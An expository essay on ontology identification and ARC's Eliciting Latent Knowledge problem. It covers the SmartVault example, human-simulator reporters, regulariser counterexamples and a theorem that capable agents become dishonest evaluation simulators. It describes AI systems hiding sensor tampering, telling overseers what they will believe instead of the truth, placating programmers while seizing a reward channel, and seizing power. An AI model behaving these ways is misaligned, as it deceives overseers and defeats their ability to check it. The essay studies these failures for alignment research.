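# Is ontology identification the core problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge?

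## Matching an AI's concepts to human ones, from 2011 to 2021

Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK) is the problem of training an AI system to report what it knows, including facts that its human overseers cannot check. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group, posed it in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu. Most of that report is about one sub-problem, ontology identification. In this literature, an ontology is the set of concepts or variables in which an agent models the world. A person's ontology includes concepts such as diamonds and burglars, while a trained network's may consist only of quantities that happen to predict well. Ontology identification is the task of finding the correct correspondence between the human's ontology and the network's, so that people can learn what the network's model implies about the things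 they care about.

Whether ontology identification is the core of ELK depends on what "core" means. It could mean that no training method can solve ELK in the worst case without ontology identification. Under ARC's worst-case standard, one plausible counterexample is enough to reject a method. "Core" could also mean that ontology identification makes up most of ELK's difficulty, or only that researchers should work on it first. A person can hold any one of these views and reject the other two. The problem is also ten years older than ELK, and it changed over that time.

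### Translating a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011) is the earliest treatment of the problem that ARC knew of. It concerns an agent that has a goal stated in one model of the world and then adopts a better model. Suppose an agent that uses classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model, atoms are no longer basic and may not appear in the model at all, so the goal may no longer refer to anything in it. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

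A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, which keep the same format whatever model the agent adopts. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, works this way, maximising the values that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because builders care about changes in the world. The reward signal is a proxy for those changes, and the agent may try to manipulate it.

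De Blanc's own approach translates the agent's goal from the old ontology, O₀, into the new one, O₁. The old utility function U assigns a number to each state of O₀. De Blanc looks for a map φ from states of O₁ back to states of O₀. The map is stochastic, meaning that it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states. The agent's new utility function, U∘φ, gives each new state the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities.

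The method depends on the choice of φ. De Blanc considers only finite state models. At each step the agent takes an action x, and the model moves to a new hidden state with probabilities that depend on x and the previous state, given by a matrix Tˣ. The new state then produces a sensor reading with probabilities given by a matrix A. De Blanc wants φ to depend on the structure of the two models and to ignore the labels on their states. If the two models have nearly the same structure, φ should come close to a one-to-one matching. De Blanc reasons that both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other.

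De Blanc makes this a calculation by adding a second map in the other direction, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and requiring each model to simulate the other. If we translate a state in O₁ into O₀, work out what an action does there, and translate the result back, the answer should match what O₁ predicts directly. The same should hold starting from O₀. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁φ⁻¹ close to A₀.

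De Blanc measures each error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. This is zero when two probability distributions agree, and otherwise equals the average extra surprise of an observer who expects the approximate distribution while events follow the true one. The best pair of maps minimises the total:

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(De Blanc's displayed formula has an extra map in each sensor term, which leaves the matrix dimensions mismatched. The terms above follow the paper's prose.)

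The worked example is a corridor. The agent believes that it stands in a row of four cells, can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells. De Blanc's program searched for the maps by hill-climbing, that is, by making small changes and keeping those that lowered the total. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

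| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| New utility | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old ends match the new ends, and the new middle cell counts as about half of each old middle cell. Utility stays at 1 for the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

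This is an easy test, though, because the right end has its own sensor reading, so the sensors largely determine the answer. The map is vague exactly where cells look alike. If the goal had been to stand in the second old cell, the same φ would have given the new middle cell a utility of 0.503, and it is hard to say whether that is right. De Blanc observes that translating from one ontology to the other and back nearly recovers the starting state. This is true of the ends, but the new middle cell returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

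De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, covers only finite state models and becomes computationally intractable for large ontologies. Even in the corridor example, the search found several local optima. The paper leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when a model is continuous. ARC later made a more basic objection, that the method can map a world with doctored sensors to the world those sensors show.

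### Finding diamonds in an unknown model

De Blanc's agent at least has both models written out in the same format. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, considered the case in which nobody knows the format. Soares wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had published de Blanc's paper under an earlier name. According to MIRI's announcement, *New report*, it was the fifth of six reports setting out the institute's research agenda.

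Soares starts from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's formal measure of intelligence, which scores an agent by the reward it collects across all computable environments, with more weight on the simple ones. Suppose the reward depends on smiling faces in a video stream. An agent with a high score will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Penalties might prevent this for a while, but a capable agent could placate its programmers while it looked for a way to take over the reward channel permanently. Soares concludes that success has to be measured by what happens in the environment as well as by what the agent observes.

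In this formalism, what happens in the environment is the run of a Turing machine, in effect an arbitrary computer program, together with a record of the agent's actions and observations. Goals are stated in different terms, such as money or flourishing humans. To set aside the vagueness of human values, Soares picks a goal that physics seems to define exactly, the amount of diamond. This is measured as the number of carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, added up over time. Someone still has to find those atoms inside the program, a problem Soares calls ontology identification.

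Any accurate model of a world that contains diamond presumably has some internal structure that roughly corresponds to atoms. But Soares warns that if the model is based on quantum mechanics, the correspondence may be "convoluted and full of edge cases". The model may also use physics that no human has thought of. Soares offers no method for solving the problem and cites de Blanc's paper as a preliminary examination of it.

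Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page from an online reference work on AI alignment, turns the same example into an exercise in designing a program that, given unlimited computing power, would convert as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The designer may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of, since there may be something beneath quarks. Even a designer who knew exactly what diamonds are might be unable to find them in the agent's model. *Ontology identification*, a tutorial on the same material, describes a programmer who shows the AI graphite, buckytubes and a diamond on a webcam to see which parts of its model become active. The AI then revises its representation to save computation, and the programmer again doesn't know which part represents carbon.

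One could fix the AI's representation of the world in advance. Arbital describes AIXI-atomic, a variant of AIXI that considers only universes of classical atoms, all represented in one format. A short routine can then measure diamond by counting the carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours. In the real universe, the agent's experiments will eventually reveal quantum effects. The simplest hypothesis it can still consider is then a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and feeds the results to the agent's webcam. The routine finds no basic carbon atoms in the simulated part, so the agent acts to increase the amount of diamond in the imagined universe outside the computer. Arbital does not predict what behaviour would follow.

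The common-sense response is for the agent to decide that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, and to keep pursuing its goal. Arbital calls this step utility rebinding and says no candidate formula for it is known. Rebinding also raises new questions, such as whether carbon-14 still counts as carbon once the agent knows about neutrons, since it has two more of them than ordinary carbon. Arbital likens this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person, a question that arises once people see minds as made of parts and meet a mind with only some of the human ones. The difficulty can arise without new physics, because an AI is likely to find a more efficient way of representing diamonds long before it discovers that they consist of something unexpected.

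A comment below the Arbital page disputes this framing, calling the problem an artefact of the toy example, which tempts people to write a goal by hand into a particular ontology. The commenter argues that a realistic system would learn from its perceptions what a word like "programmer" refers to, and would relearn the reference in the same way under a new physical theory. The commenter grants that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but thinks this is a strange way to approach it. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis at the University of Tartu, questions the label, treating "ontology identification" as an umbrella term for many problems, which differ in difficulty and need different methods.

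### The vault and the two reporters

ARC's version uses the approach that the Arbital commenter recommended. Instead of programming in the concept of a diamond, people label examples for the system to learn from, but the difficulty of matching its concepts to human ones reappears in the training data.

Christiano and colleagues describe a SmartVault, a building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. An AI operates it because the actuators are too complicated for the owner. Its main component is a predictor, a model that takes camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show next. The AI searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, and one of them might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera in a way that leaves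 the predicted footage looking good.

But the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation to forecast that footage correctly. So the owner would like to ask it whether the diamond is still on the pedestal. ARC's set-up therefore adds a reporter, a component that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions. People can supply training answers only for situations they understand, such as a vault run by a weak AI whose tampering is always obvious. The hope is that a reporter trained on these easy cases will also answer truthfully in the hard ones.

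To see how this could fail, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor and the human both reason with Bayes nets, webs of variables linked by arrows that show which depend on which, but that their variables differ. They acknowledge that no real network is this tidy, but a worst-case method has to work for every plausible predictor, including this one. Under these assumptions, two reporters fit the training data.

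The first is the direct translator, which is the one people want. It maps the predictor's own beliefs into human concepts. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, and the human has a single variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "inside a robber's pack". The translator searches the points for the diamond and sets the human variable to match.

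The second is the human simulator. It uses only the footage and the actions from the predictor's state, infers what a person would believe after seeing them, and reports that belief.

| Situation | What a person would answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe and visible | Present | Present | Present |
| Theft plain on camera | Gone | Gone | Gone |
| Theft hidden by tampering, absent from training | Present | Gone | Present |

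Training covers only situations like those in the first two rows, where the person's answer is true. A truthful reporter and a human simulator, which copies the person's answer, therefore both match every label. They have the same loss, the measure of error that training tries to reduce, so the data don't determine which one gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the network, will produce. More examples of the same kind will not change this. If a person mislabels a case, the human simulator reproduces the mistake and scores better than the truthful reporter. If training produces the human simulator, the search for good-looking plans again favours any tampering that would fool a person.

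Christiano and colleagues define ontology identification as the special case of ELK in which the learned model does inference in a probabilistic model that corresponds in some way to the human one, so that the main challenge is to work out the correspondence. They use a separate heading, learned optimisation, for cases in which the trained model itself runs a search or a learning process.

The report's examples of ontology mismatch, where an AI's concepts don't match human ones, extend well beyond physics. In one, humans think in terms of rigid bodies while the AI thinks in terms of atoms. ARC finds this picture useful but does not expect it to come true. An AI might instead predict events using alien principles of sociology that never refer to any individual's beliefs. ARC worries most about a messy mismatch, in which the model's internal quantities are not recognisable as abstractions at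 all. De Blanc's assumption that two good models of the same reality will resemble each other seems weakest in this case.

ARC acknowledges that it has no precise account of what the translating functions in its definition should be, or of why such functions should exist. Informally, the predictor's variables correspond to reality, reality corresponds to the human's variables, and the translator combines these two correspondences. Unlike de Blanc, ARC has no exact criterion for a good map, and relies on cases where anyone can see that an answer is wrong.

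### From the agent's goals to the overseer's questions

ARC intended to use "ontology identification" in roughly the same sense as the earlier work, and it credits MIRI's researchers with being interested in the problem long before it was. But ARC changed the problem in two ways.

De Blanc and Arbital consider an agent that has a goal and must translate it into a new ontology as it learns. In ARC's SmartVault example, the goals belong to people rather than to the predictor, and people have to interpret a network that gradient descent has already produced. Christiano and colleagues regard this as mostly a difference of framing, but it changes the information available. De Blanc could compare two explicit models state by state. In ARC's version, nobody has written down the human model, and the trainer has only people's answers, which a reporter can imitate without translating anything.

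The other change is that ARC restricts the problem to what it calls narrow elicitation, which means getting right answers only to questions that are already clear to humans and have unambiguous answers. If a thief quickly swaps the diamond for a fake, the reporter must say that the diamond is gone. If someone replaces its atoms one by one with new carbon over many years, ARC does not mind what the reporter says. The restriction excludes carbon-14 and the chimpanzee for the same reason.

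In ARC's other examples, the reporter has to say correctly whether things look normal for the normal reason. Suppose an AI models a room as constantly shifting fields, and someone asks whether this is the same chair as a minute ago. The AI should say yes, because the chair's persistence explains, in human terms, why it looks the same. But if someone has secretly replaced the chair with a look-alike, it is plainly false that the same chair has been there all along. Similarly, a strawberry that an AI has assembled from scratch may or may not count as a strawberry, but it certainly did not grow on a plant. The reporter does not have to teach people new concepts. If the overseers believed that miasma causes flu, narrow elicitation would not require the AI to explain viruses to them.

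Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that this is enough for safety. If AI systems can keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. If it is ever unclear whether humans are alive and healthy, something has already gone wrong. They acknowledge that a narrow reporter would not warn someone about an advertisement chosen so cleverly that, five years later, it had changed the person's values. ARC has a separate, tentative plan for dealing with such subtle manipulation.

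The authors considered calling their report "narrow ontology identification". They chose a new name partly because their focus had moved so far from the earlier work, and partly because they could not state ontology identification precisely, since they had no well-defined way to separate it from learned optimisation. They also saw an argument for keeping the old name, which was that ELK is so broad that solving it probably means overcoming many other difficulties too, and ontology identification might be more productive to work on.

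## The case that ontology identification is the core of ELK

ARC bases its argument for concentrating on ontology identification largely on the failure of other ideas. Christiano and colleagues describe their method as a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a way the predictor and the humans might think about the world, and the builder explains what the reporter should do in that case. The breaker then looks for a bad reporter that training might produce instead. The builder can ask for details or object that the scenario is inconsistent or implausible. If the objection fails, the builder needs a new strategy. The breaker won the first round by pointing to the human simulator in the SmartVault example.

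ARC accepts counterexamples that are unlikely but plausible, because it fears that a method that works for human-level AI might fail soon afterwards, before anyone has time to develop another. In any counterexample, though, the reporter's answer must be unambiguously wrong, and there must be good reason to think that the AI knows better. The builder's strategy must also be competitive, which means that it uses only a little more computation than training the same AI without any safeguard.

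### Better training data

In the first round, training did not penalize the human simulator because the labels came from people who knew only what they could see. One remedy is to get labels from a trusted person who operates the vault, tries to fool other people who are watching, and then records what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that copies the observer now gets the label wrong, while the direct translator gets it right.

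The breaker responds with a reporter that reasons like a more thorough human. It still works within the human Bayes net, but it checks for as many of the hundred vulnerabilities as it can. It misses the operator's trick only when the predictor has missed it too, and then the direct translator also answers wrongly, so the labels no longer distinguish the two reporters. Their answers differ later, when the vault's AI corrupts the camera's memory by exploiting a fact about transistors that isn't in the human net. ARC still calls this reporter a human simulator, although it outperforms any actual observer.

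People could add such facts to their net by learning more science, and AI assistants could speed this up. Proposals for doing this safely, such as debate and iterated amplification, break a hard task into pieces small enough for a person to check. Christiano and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that these proposals work. But gradient descent only has to improve the network's forecasts, whereas people have to understand each change they make to their net, and ARC sees no reason to expect both to reach the same knowledge with the same effort. For example, a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does might take far more compute to train than a successor to AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, that only predicts the shape. A competitive method could therefore use up its compute budget while the predictor still knows things that people don't. A reporter that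 reasons with the best net people can understand at that point would match every label.

This counterexample rests on a guess about how efficient science is compared with gradient descent. ARC accepts that a builder could defeat it by showing that groups of people doing science can learn anything that gradient descent can, but ARC doesn't see how to show this.

Imitative generalisation, a more speculative proposal, is meant to let people benefit directly from gradient descent. It searches over possible changes to the human Bayes net and learns to predict the forecasts a person would make, with AI help, after adopting each one. It then selects the change that gives the best forecasts, penalising changes that people find improbable. The person uses the new net to operate the vault and label the results. If all goes well, the change adds a better account of transistors and leaves "diamond" and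 "robber" as they were. In the worst case, the best net has no such variables, or has variables with the same names but different meanings. The person can then forecast the footage extremely well but cannot tell whether the diamond is there.

At this point the person has everything that the predictor has, except a way to connect it to familiar things. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code for a simulation of our universe from the aliens who run it. Science might have needed tens of thousands of years to discover that code, but people who could watch it run might match its parts to everyday objects in a few years, and the right match might be obvious once they found it. ARC does not expect anyone to have those years during training. It wants to describe how people would recognise the right match for any net they might receive and use that description to train a reporter,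 but it does not have such a description.

ARC defines ontology identification as a special case of ELK, so it follows almost by definition that no method can solve ELK in the worst case without solving ontology identification. The sequence of strategies adds the less trivial point that this special case stays hard even if the builder has accurate labels, honest assistants and people who can learn the best available model. ARC also tried other simple kinds of predictor and found that similar counterexamples applied to all of them.

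### Penalties on the wrong reporter

If the data cannot separate the two reporters, training might still favour the direct translator because of its structure. ARC considers adding a regulariser, a penalty on some feature of the reporter other than its answers. Training then minimises

L + λR

where L is the error on the labels, R is the penalty and λ is a positive number that sets the penalty's weight. Both reporters have the same L, so training should prefer whichever has the smaller R, whatever the value of λ.

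The first candidate for R is complexity, or how much information it takes to specify the reporter. The human simulator has to contain the whole human model, including how all its concepts relate to one another, while the direct translator only has to specify where each concept appears in the predictor. That seems to favour the translator. But the human model has a fixed size, and the translator's instructions may get longer as the predictor grows. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose the human model costs 1,000,000 bits and translation costs 10 bits for each node in the predictor's Bayes net:

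| Nodes in the predictor | Cost of direct translator (bits) | Cost of human simulator (bits) | Penalty favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | Direct translator |
| 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 | Human simulator |

Halving the complexity of translation would only move the crossover to 200,000 nodes. The complexity doesn't have to rise linearly either, since the breaker only needs it to exceed the fixed complexity eventually. Training a separate reporter for each narrow question doesn't prevent this, because if the predictor describes the world as fields, even the number of people in a room could take a very long translation.

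Christiano and colleagues concede that their physical examples are unrealistic and that physics has a limited number of layers to add. They also give a more precise example in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. The humans in this world observe only the number of live cells in each large block, and think in terms of a few kinds of object that move or flicker. The translator has to store the exact pattern of cells that makes up each object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues argue that the human rules for how objects behave grow more slowly, so for large enough objects the translator becomes more complex than those rules.

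A penalty on computation time is more promising. The human simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, whereas the translator might look up the answer. The translator could still be slow in a large predictor, since in one with 10¹³ nodes almost any answer might depend on a great many of them. But unlike its complexity, the human simulator's running time isn't fixed, because it does the best inference it can and there is no limit to how hard inference can be. The translator can reuse inference that the predictor has already done, and the time this saves might grow with the predictor.

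The breaker replies that the training questions may be too easy for the saved computation to matter. If a modest amount of inference answers all of them, the human simulator again needs a roughly fixed amount of computation, and translation is slower when the predictor is large enough. Harder questions do not necessarily help. For example, neither the human simulator nor the predictor could decrypt an encrypted message, so the translator would have no answer to look up. The builder needs questions that are hard to answer from the footage, that the predictor has nevertheless worked out, and that take the least computation to answer by translation. ARC cannot rule out that such a data set exists, and it thinks this counterexample leaves the builder much more hope than the earlier ones.

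ARC's other penalties run into related problems. ARC could penalise the reporter for relying on whatever the predictor computes last, such as the finished footage, but a reporter can then save time by answering as soon as it is clear what a human will believe, which may be before the robber has decided whether to steal anything. A penalty on reporters that work with many different predictors fails if a human simulator can use little computation to check that it has the expected predictor, and give nonsense answers for any other. Penalising answers that are inconsistent across different inputs fails if the reporter can find consistent false answers using an amount of computation that doesn't grow with the predictor.

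ARC thinks that de Blanc's method, which scores a map by how well the two models simulate each other, has a similar weakness. Suppose the diamond is gone, but someone has doctored the sensors so that it looks safe to a human. Mapping the real state to the one in which the diamond is safe reproduces the human model's predictions exactly, so the method scores that map higher than one that identifies the tampering. De Blanc did not claim to have a worst-case solution.

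These counterexamples defeat particular penalties but don't prove that every penalty must fail. Christiano and colleagues at first thought the hard part was finding any training objective that favors the direct translator over the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques seemed to handle the simplest version of the problem, and they could no longer tell whether there was a fundamental difficulty or just many technical ones. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution to ELK is possible at perhaps 50%.

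### Why ARC starts with ontology identification

ARC tentatively divides ELK into two difficulties, ontology identification and learned optimisation. It calls ontology identification the "base case", as in a recursive procedure, where the solution to the simplest case is part of the solution to the others.

Suppose the predictor recognises what objects a scene contains and then trains a small model to simulate how they interact. This inner model may hold knowledge that exists nowhere else in the predictor. To report that knowledge, the reporter would have to learn how to translate the inner model, which is a small ELK problem, and it would have to do this again for each new input. It might instead take the shortcut of training an inner reporter to answer as a human would. This would match the labels just as well, but it would recreate the human simulator problem inside the reporter.

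To prevent this, the designers have to encourage the inner training process to use a good ELK method, which is hard to do before they have one. Christiano and colleagues sketch several remedies. People could use imitative generalisation to locate the inner model and then apply ELK to it themselves. They could require the reporter to supply evidence that each answer is good, of the same kind that a solution to ELK provides. Or the solution to ontology identification might carry over to inner models unchanged, although ARC doubts that the penalties it has tried would do so. All of these depend on a solution to the simpler problem. The simpler problem doesn't depend on this one, because a researcher can study a predictor that does inference in one fixed net without considering predictors that train models of their own.

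Christiano reached ontology identification from the other direction. The original worry was that gradient descent might produce a capable agent that pursues its own goals. One possible response was to use imitative generalisation to learn what such an agent would know, without building it. But if that knowledge is in an alien form, people who acquire it can't use it or tell whether the agent's plans are dangerous.

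This is a reasonable argument about what to work on first, but it doesn't show how much of the difficulty lies in each part. The base case could be indispensable and still be the easier part, and ARC's own guesses at ontology identification's share of the remaining difficulty ranged from 5% to 50%. Because the line between the two difficulties is blurred, ARC also distrusts research that assumes a solution to one to study the other, since work on each could miss the same key problem.

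### Claims about alignment as a whole

Some researchers claim more broadly that much of alignment comes down to the same problem. ARC's version concerns outer alignment, the task of constructing a reward that people would be happy for an AI to maximise. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI called Cakey that learns to bake cakes for human ratings, and eventually seizes power and forces everyone to give it top marks. They hope instead to extract the knowledge Cakey would have gained and let people use it, with AI help, to score possible futures. The most useful knowledge might be opaque, such as a physics simulation, and someone would then have to work out where it represents people and whether they are alive. ARC looked for hard cases throughout this plan and concluded that much of the difficulty was in this last step.

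John Wentworth made a similar claim in *The Pointers Problem* (2020), about a year before ARC's report. Wentworth observes that people's values mostly concern things they infer rather than observe directly. Someone may care about strangers they will never meet, and want them to be happy, not just seem happy. Wentworth models such a person as an agent that maximises expected utility, where the utility depends on latent variables, which are variables in the agent's model that it doesn't observe directly. The pointers problem is to find which functions of which variables in the environment, or in another model, correspond to these latent variables, if any do, and to say what "correspond" means.

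An AI helping this person may make wrong predictions if it uses their model of the world, but a better model may not contain the variables they care about. Wentworth gives the example of an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks for a ranking. The person ranks worlds low when the pictures include news reports of mass graves, so the AI learns to prefer genocides that go unreported. This AI makes the same error as the human simulator, because it has learned what the person believes about each world and treats that as what is true there.

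*The Pointers Problem* describes its subject as the primary conceptual barrier to alignment, except for AI that purely imitates humans. Wentworth has also written that outer alignment is mostly the pointer problem. Christiano and colleagues hold the same view and regard the pointers problem as essentially equivalent to ontology identification. Wentworth's version is broader in one respect, since it includes people who value things that don't exist, such as the happiness of ghosts, and narrow elicitation excludes these cases. Wentworth shows convincingly that several familiar failures have one cause, at least in a simple model. The claim that this cause is the primary barrier has less support, because the post doesn't compare it with other alignment problems. Wentworth treats inner alignment, or getting an AI to pursue the goal its designers specified, as a separate problem.

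Wentworth argues that it is not enough for an AI to know what people mean by "happy" or "diamond", which a sceptic might expect of any capable AI because it will understand English. Suppose training rewards an AI whenever a person presses a button, and the person promises to press it in return for the design of a fusion generator. The AI may know exactly what the person wants and still supply a design with side effects that nobody will notice until after the button is pressed. Wentworth's answer seems right for ELK, although the sceptic can reply that the example shows a problem of motivation and that the AI has already found the right correspondence. ARC's counterexamples already assume an AI that can predict how people use words, and a human simulator depends on that ability.

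Another argument for the wider claim, which alignment researchers have debated online, concerns the inputs that a value function takes. Many plans for aligning AI involve first obtaining a model of human values and then building an AI to optimise it. The first step produces a function, U_human, that assigns a number to each state of the world as humans describe it. The AI needs a function, U_AI, that assigns a number to each state as the AI describes it. So the plan requires a translation τ from the AI's states to the human ones:

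U_AI = U_human ∘ τ

This has the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ. When people train an AI by rating videos of its behaviour, the training implicitly uses a τ that maps each video to what the viewers think is happening, which makes it a human simulator. Better psychology would not remove the need for a translation, because even a perfect account of what people want would be in human terms. The argument may not apply to some plans, such as using AI only for tasks that people can judge correctly from what they see. It is also less clear how far the argument applies to plans that rely on an AI's willingness to accept correction.

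One critic of this argument compares ontology identification to the no-free-lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method is better than another on average over all possible problems. Every practical method has to get around these theorems, yet thinking about them rarely helps anyone design one. The argument's author agrees that ontology identification could be similar, if ordinary training produces the direct translator, but considers it dangerous to rely on this without better arguments. Machine learning has a long record of generalising well despite the theorems, and the author knew of no comparable record for translation between ontologies. Experiments on whether AI systems form human-like concepts can help settle whether the comparison holds.

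Another commenter suggests deliberately training a human simulator and letting the simulated humans solve the problem. This would still require some ontology identification to make sure the result simulates humans and not a hostile AI, but perhaps less than the general problem does.

Another objection is that the same failure can be described as human bias. If someone rewards doctored footage, one can say that the person values the real diamond but is biased towards footage that shows a diamond. A complete model of human bias would then include the translation. The author accepts this but still finds it useful to treat the translation separately, because anyone who could solve that part could probably apply the solution directly to ELK, without first building a detailed model of human irrationality.

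## The case that the main difficulty lies elsewhere

ARC was unsure whether ontology identification was 50% or only 5% of ELK's remaining difficulty. Christiano and colleagues thought learned optimisation might be straightforward once researchers had solved ontology identification, but that it might instead contain most of the difficulty. Other researchers have said the difficulty lies in how honesty generalises, in mistaken training labels, or in what the training data leave out about human values.

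### Optimisation inside the predictor

Search inside a predictor becomes a problem when the predictor trains an inner model, because the reporter then needs an inner reporter, which may itself be a human simulator. A predictor that does inference in a Bayes net is already searching for good explanations, but ARC expects a good reporter to handle that, and logical deduction, in much the same way.

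Training an inner reporter for each input need not take much extra computation. The predictor is already solving a learning problem for every input, so if ELK adds little computation to training a model, it should add little here too. But if the ELK method depends on human effort, the reporter can't get people's help for each forecast, so it would have to learn enough about people to do without that help.

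ARC also considers a predictor that uses an inner model to decide what to write on a scratchpad to reach a good forecast. Knowledge can build up in both the inner model and the algorithm running on the scratchpad, so one ELK problem becomes two smaller ones. The algorithm could be nothing like a neural network, and in the extreme case the predictor might design a new AI and run it. ARC leaves that case to future people and AI systems, as long as those AI systems are motivated to solve it.

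ARC's practical advice suggests that learned optimisation is the harder problem, at least for the methods it had in 2021. ARC said that if someone handed it a powerful AI with little warning, it would train many reporters with different penalties and data, and distrust any plan for which even one reporter mentioned tampering. Christiano and colleagues thought this could plausibly work in practice for ontology identification. They expected it to "almost certainly break down" for large enough models that use learned optimisation.

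ARC even allowed that its techniques might be quite close to solving ontology identification, with most of the remaining complication coming from something better viewed as learned optimisation. A strong penalty on computation might make even a bad reporter compute the correct translation internally, because doing so is a fast way to answer many questions. The reporter would then combine the translation with shortcuts, such as answering that the diamond is safe as soon as it is clear that people will believe it is. ARC thought it plausible, though less than 50% likely, that better penalties could achieve this. People might then use imitative generalisation to learn the translation and the shortcuts separately, and keep only the translation. But the shortcuts could count towards either difficulty, which makes the 50% and 5% figures hard to interpret.

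Soares criticised ARC's plan in 2022 on related grounds. He argued that an AI might gain its most important abilities through some process other than gradient descent, much as human technology accumulated in culture rather than genes. Developers might then be unable to correct the AI through further gradient descent. Soares also expected the reporter to fail just as the AI's abilities began to work far outside its training.

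Christiano replied that ARC often considers other sources of ability, including internal search, competition between patterns of thought, and reasoning about how to think better. Aligning an internal search seemed to him much like aligning gradient descent, with two extra requirements. The outer training has to encourage the model to align its search, and an aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He tentatively thought that a successful approach to ontology identification would meet the first requirement, but he could not judge whether the second would be met without a definite alignment scheme.

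ARC plans to prevent the reporter's failure by updating it at every step of gradient descent, so that each update only has to handle small changes. Christiano asked Soares to describe a particular computation that would stay accurate in new situations while the reporter stopped tracking it. Another participant objected that finding such a description might itself be the hard part. Asking for an example is a reasonable way to decide what to work on, but a critic's failure to give one is only weak evidence that no such computation exists.

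### Honest answers without ontology mismatch

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) assumes that an AI and its developers model the world with exactly the same variables, so there is no ontology mismatch. It proves that training can still produce something like the human simulator.

They represent the world as a causal influence diagram, a network of variables linked by cause and effect, in which some variables are an agent's decisions and rewards. Someone asks the agent about a variable Y, and the agent answers after making observations o. Its answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y. It is honest if y is the most probable value according to the agent's own model, so that for every other possible value ŷ,

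Pr(Y = y | o) ≥ Pr(Y = ŷ | o)

A football referee who trusts a linesman's mistaken report is honest but not truthful. The developers usually can't observe the agent's beliefs, so they can't reward honesty directly. Instead, an evaluator makes a best guess about Y, called E, and rewards the agent for giving the same answer. An agent that always answers with E is an evaluation simulator. This is a more general term for the human simulator, since the evaluator doesn't have to be a person.

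Theorem 5.1 covers evaluators whose mistakes the agent can predict. An evaluator makes learnable mistakes if, somewhere in training, the most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth, given what the agent observes:

argmaxᵧ Pr(E = y | o) ≠ argmaxᵧ Pr(Y = y | o)

Every robustly capable agent, meaning one that acts optimally under every distribution of situations, is then a dishonest evaluation simulator. The theorem holds for almost all environments with one decision and one reward, provided that at least some changes in the environment change the best policy and that the agent's answer affects its reward only directly.

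In one of the paper's examples, an agent labels computer code as correct or incorrect, and learns from an engineer's verdicts. To add some invented numbers, suppose the agent is 90% sure that a program contains a fault. If the engineer makes random slips in 10% of cases, the chance of the verdict "incorrect" is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the program instead belongs to a kind whose faults are hard to see, the engineer might approve 80% of such programs:

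| Engineer's mistakes | Chance of reward for "incorrect" (honest) | Chance of reward for "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Random slips in 10% of cases | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| Approves 80% of programs of this kind | 0.20 | 0.80 |

Random slips leave honesty as the best policy, while predictable mistakes make dishonesty the best policy.

Theorem 5.2 covers an engineer who makes no mistakes during training but would approve some adversarial program with a subtler fault. On the training programs, an honest agent, which reports whether the code is correct, and an evaluation simulator, which predicts the engineer's verdict, give the same answers and earn the same reward. On the adversarial program, the honest agent answers "incorrect" and the evaluation simulator answers "correct". According to the theorem, a training strategy may produce the evaluation simulator if it rewards agreement with the evaluator's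 best guess and is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable on the training distributions. The theorem does not establish how likely this is.

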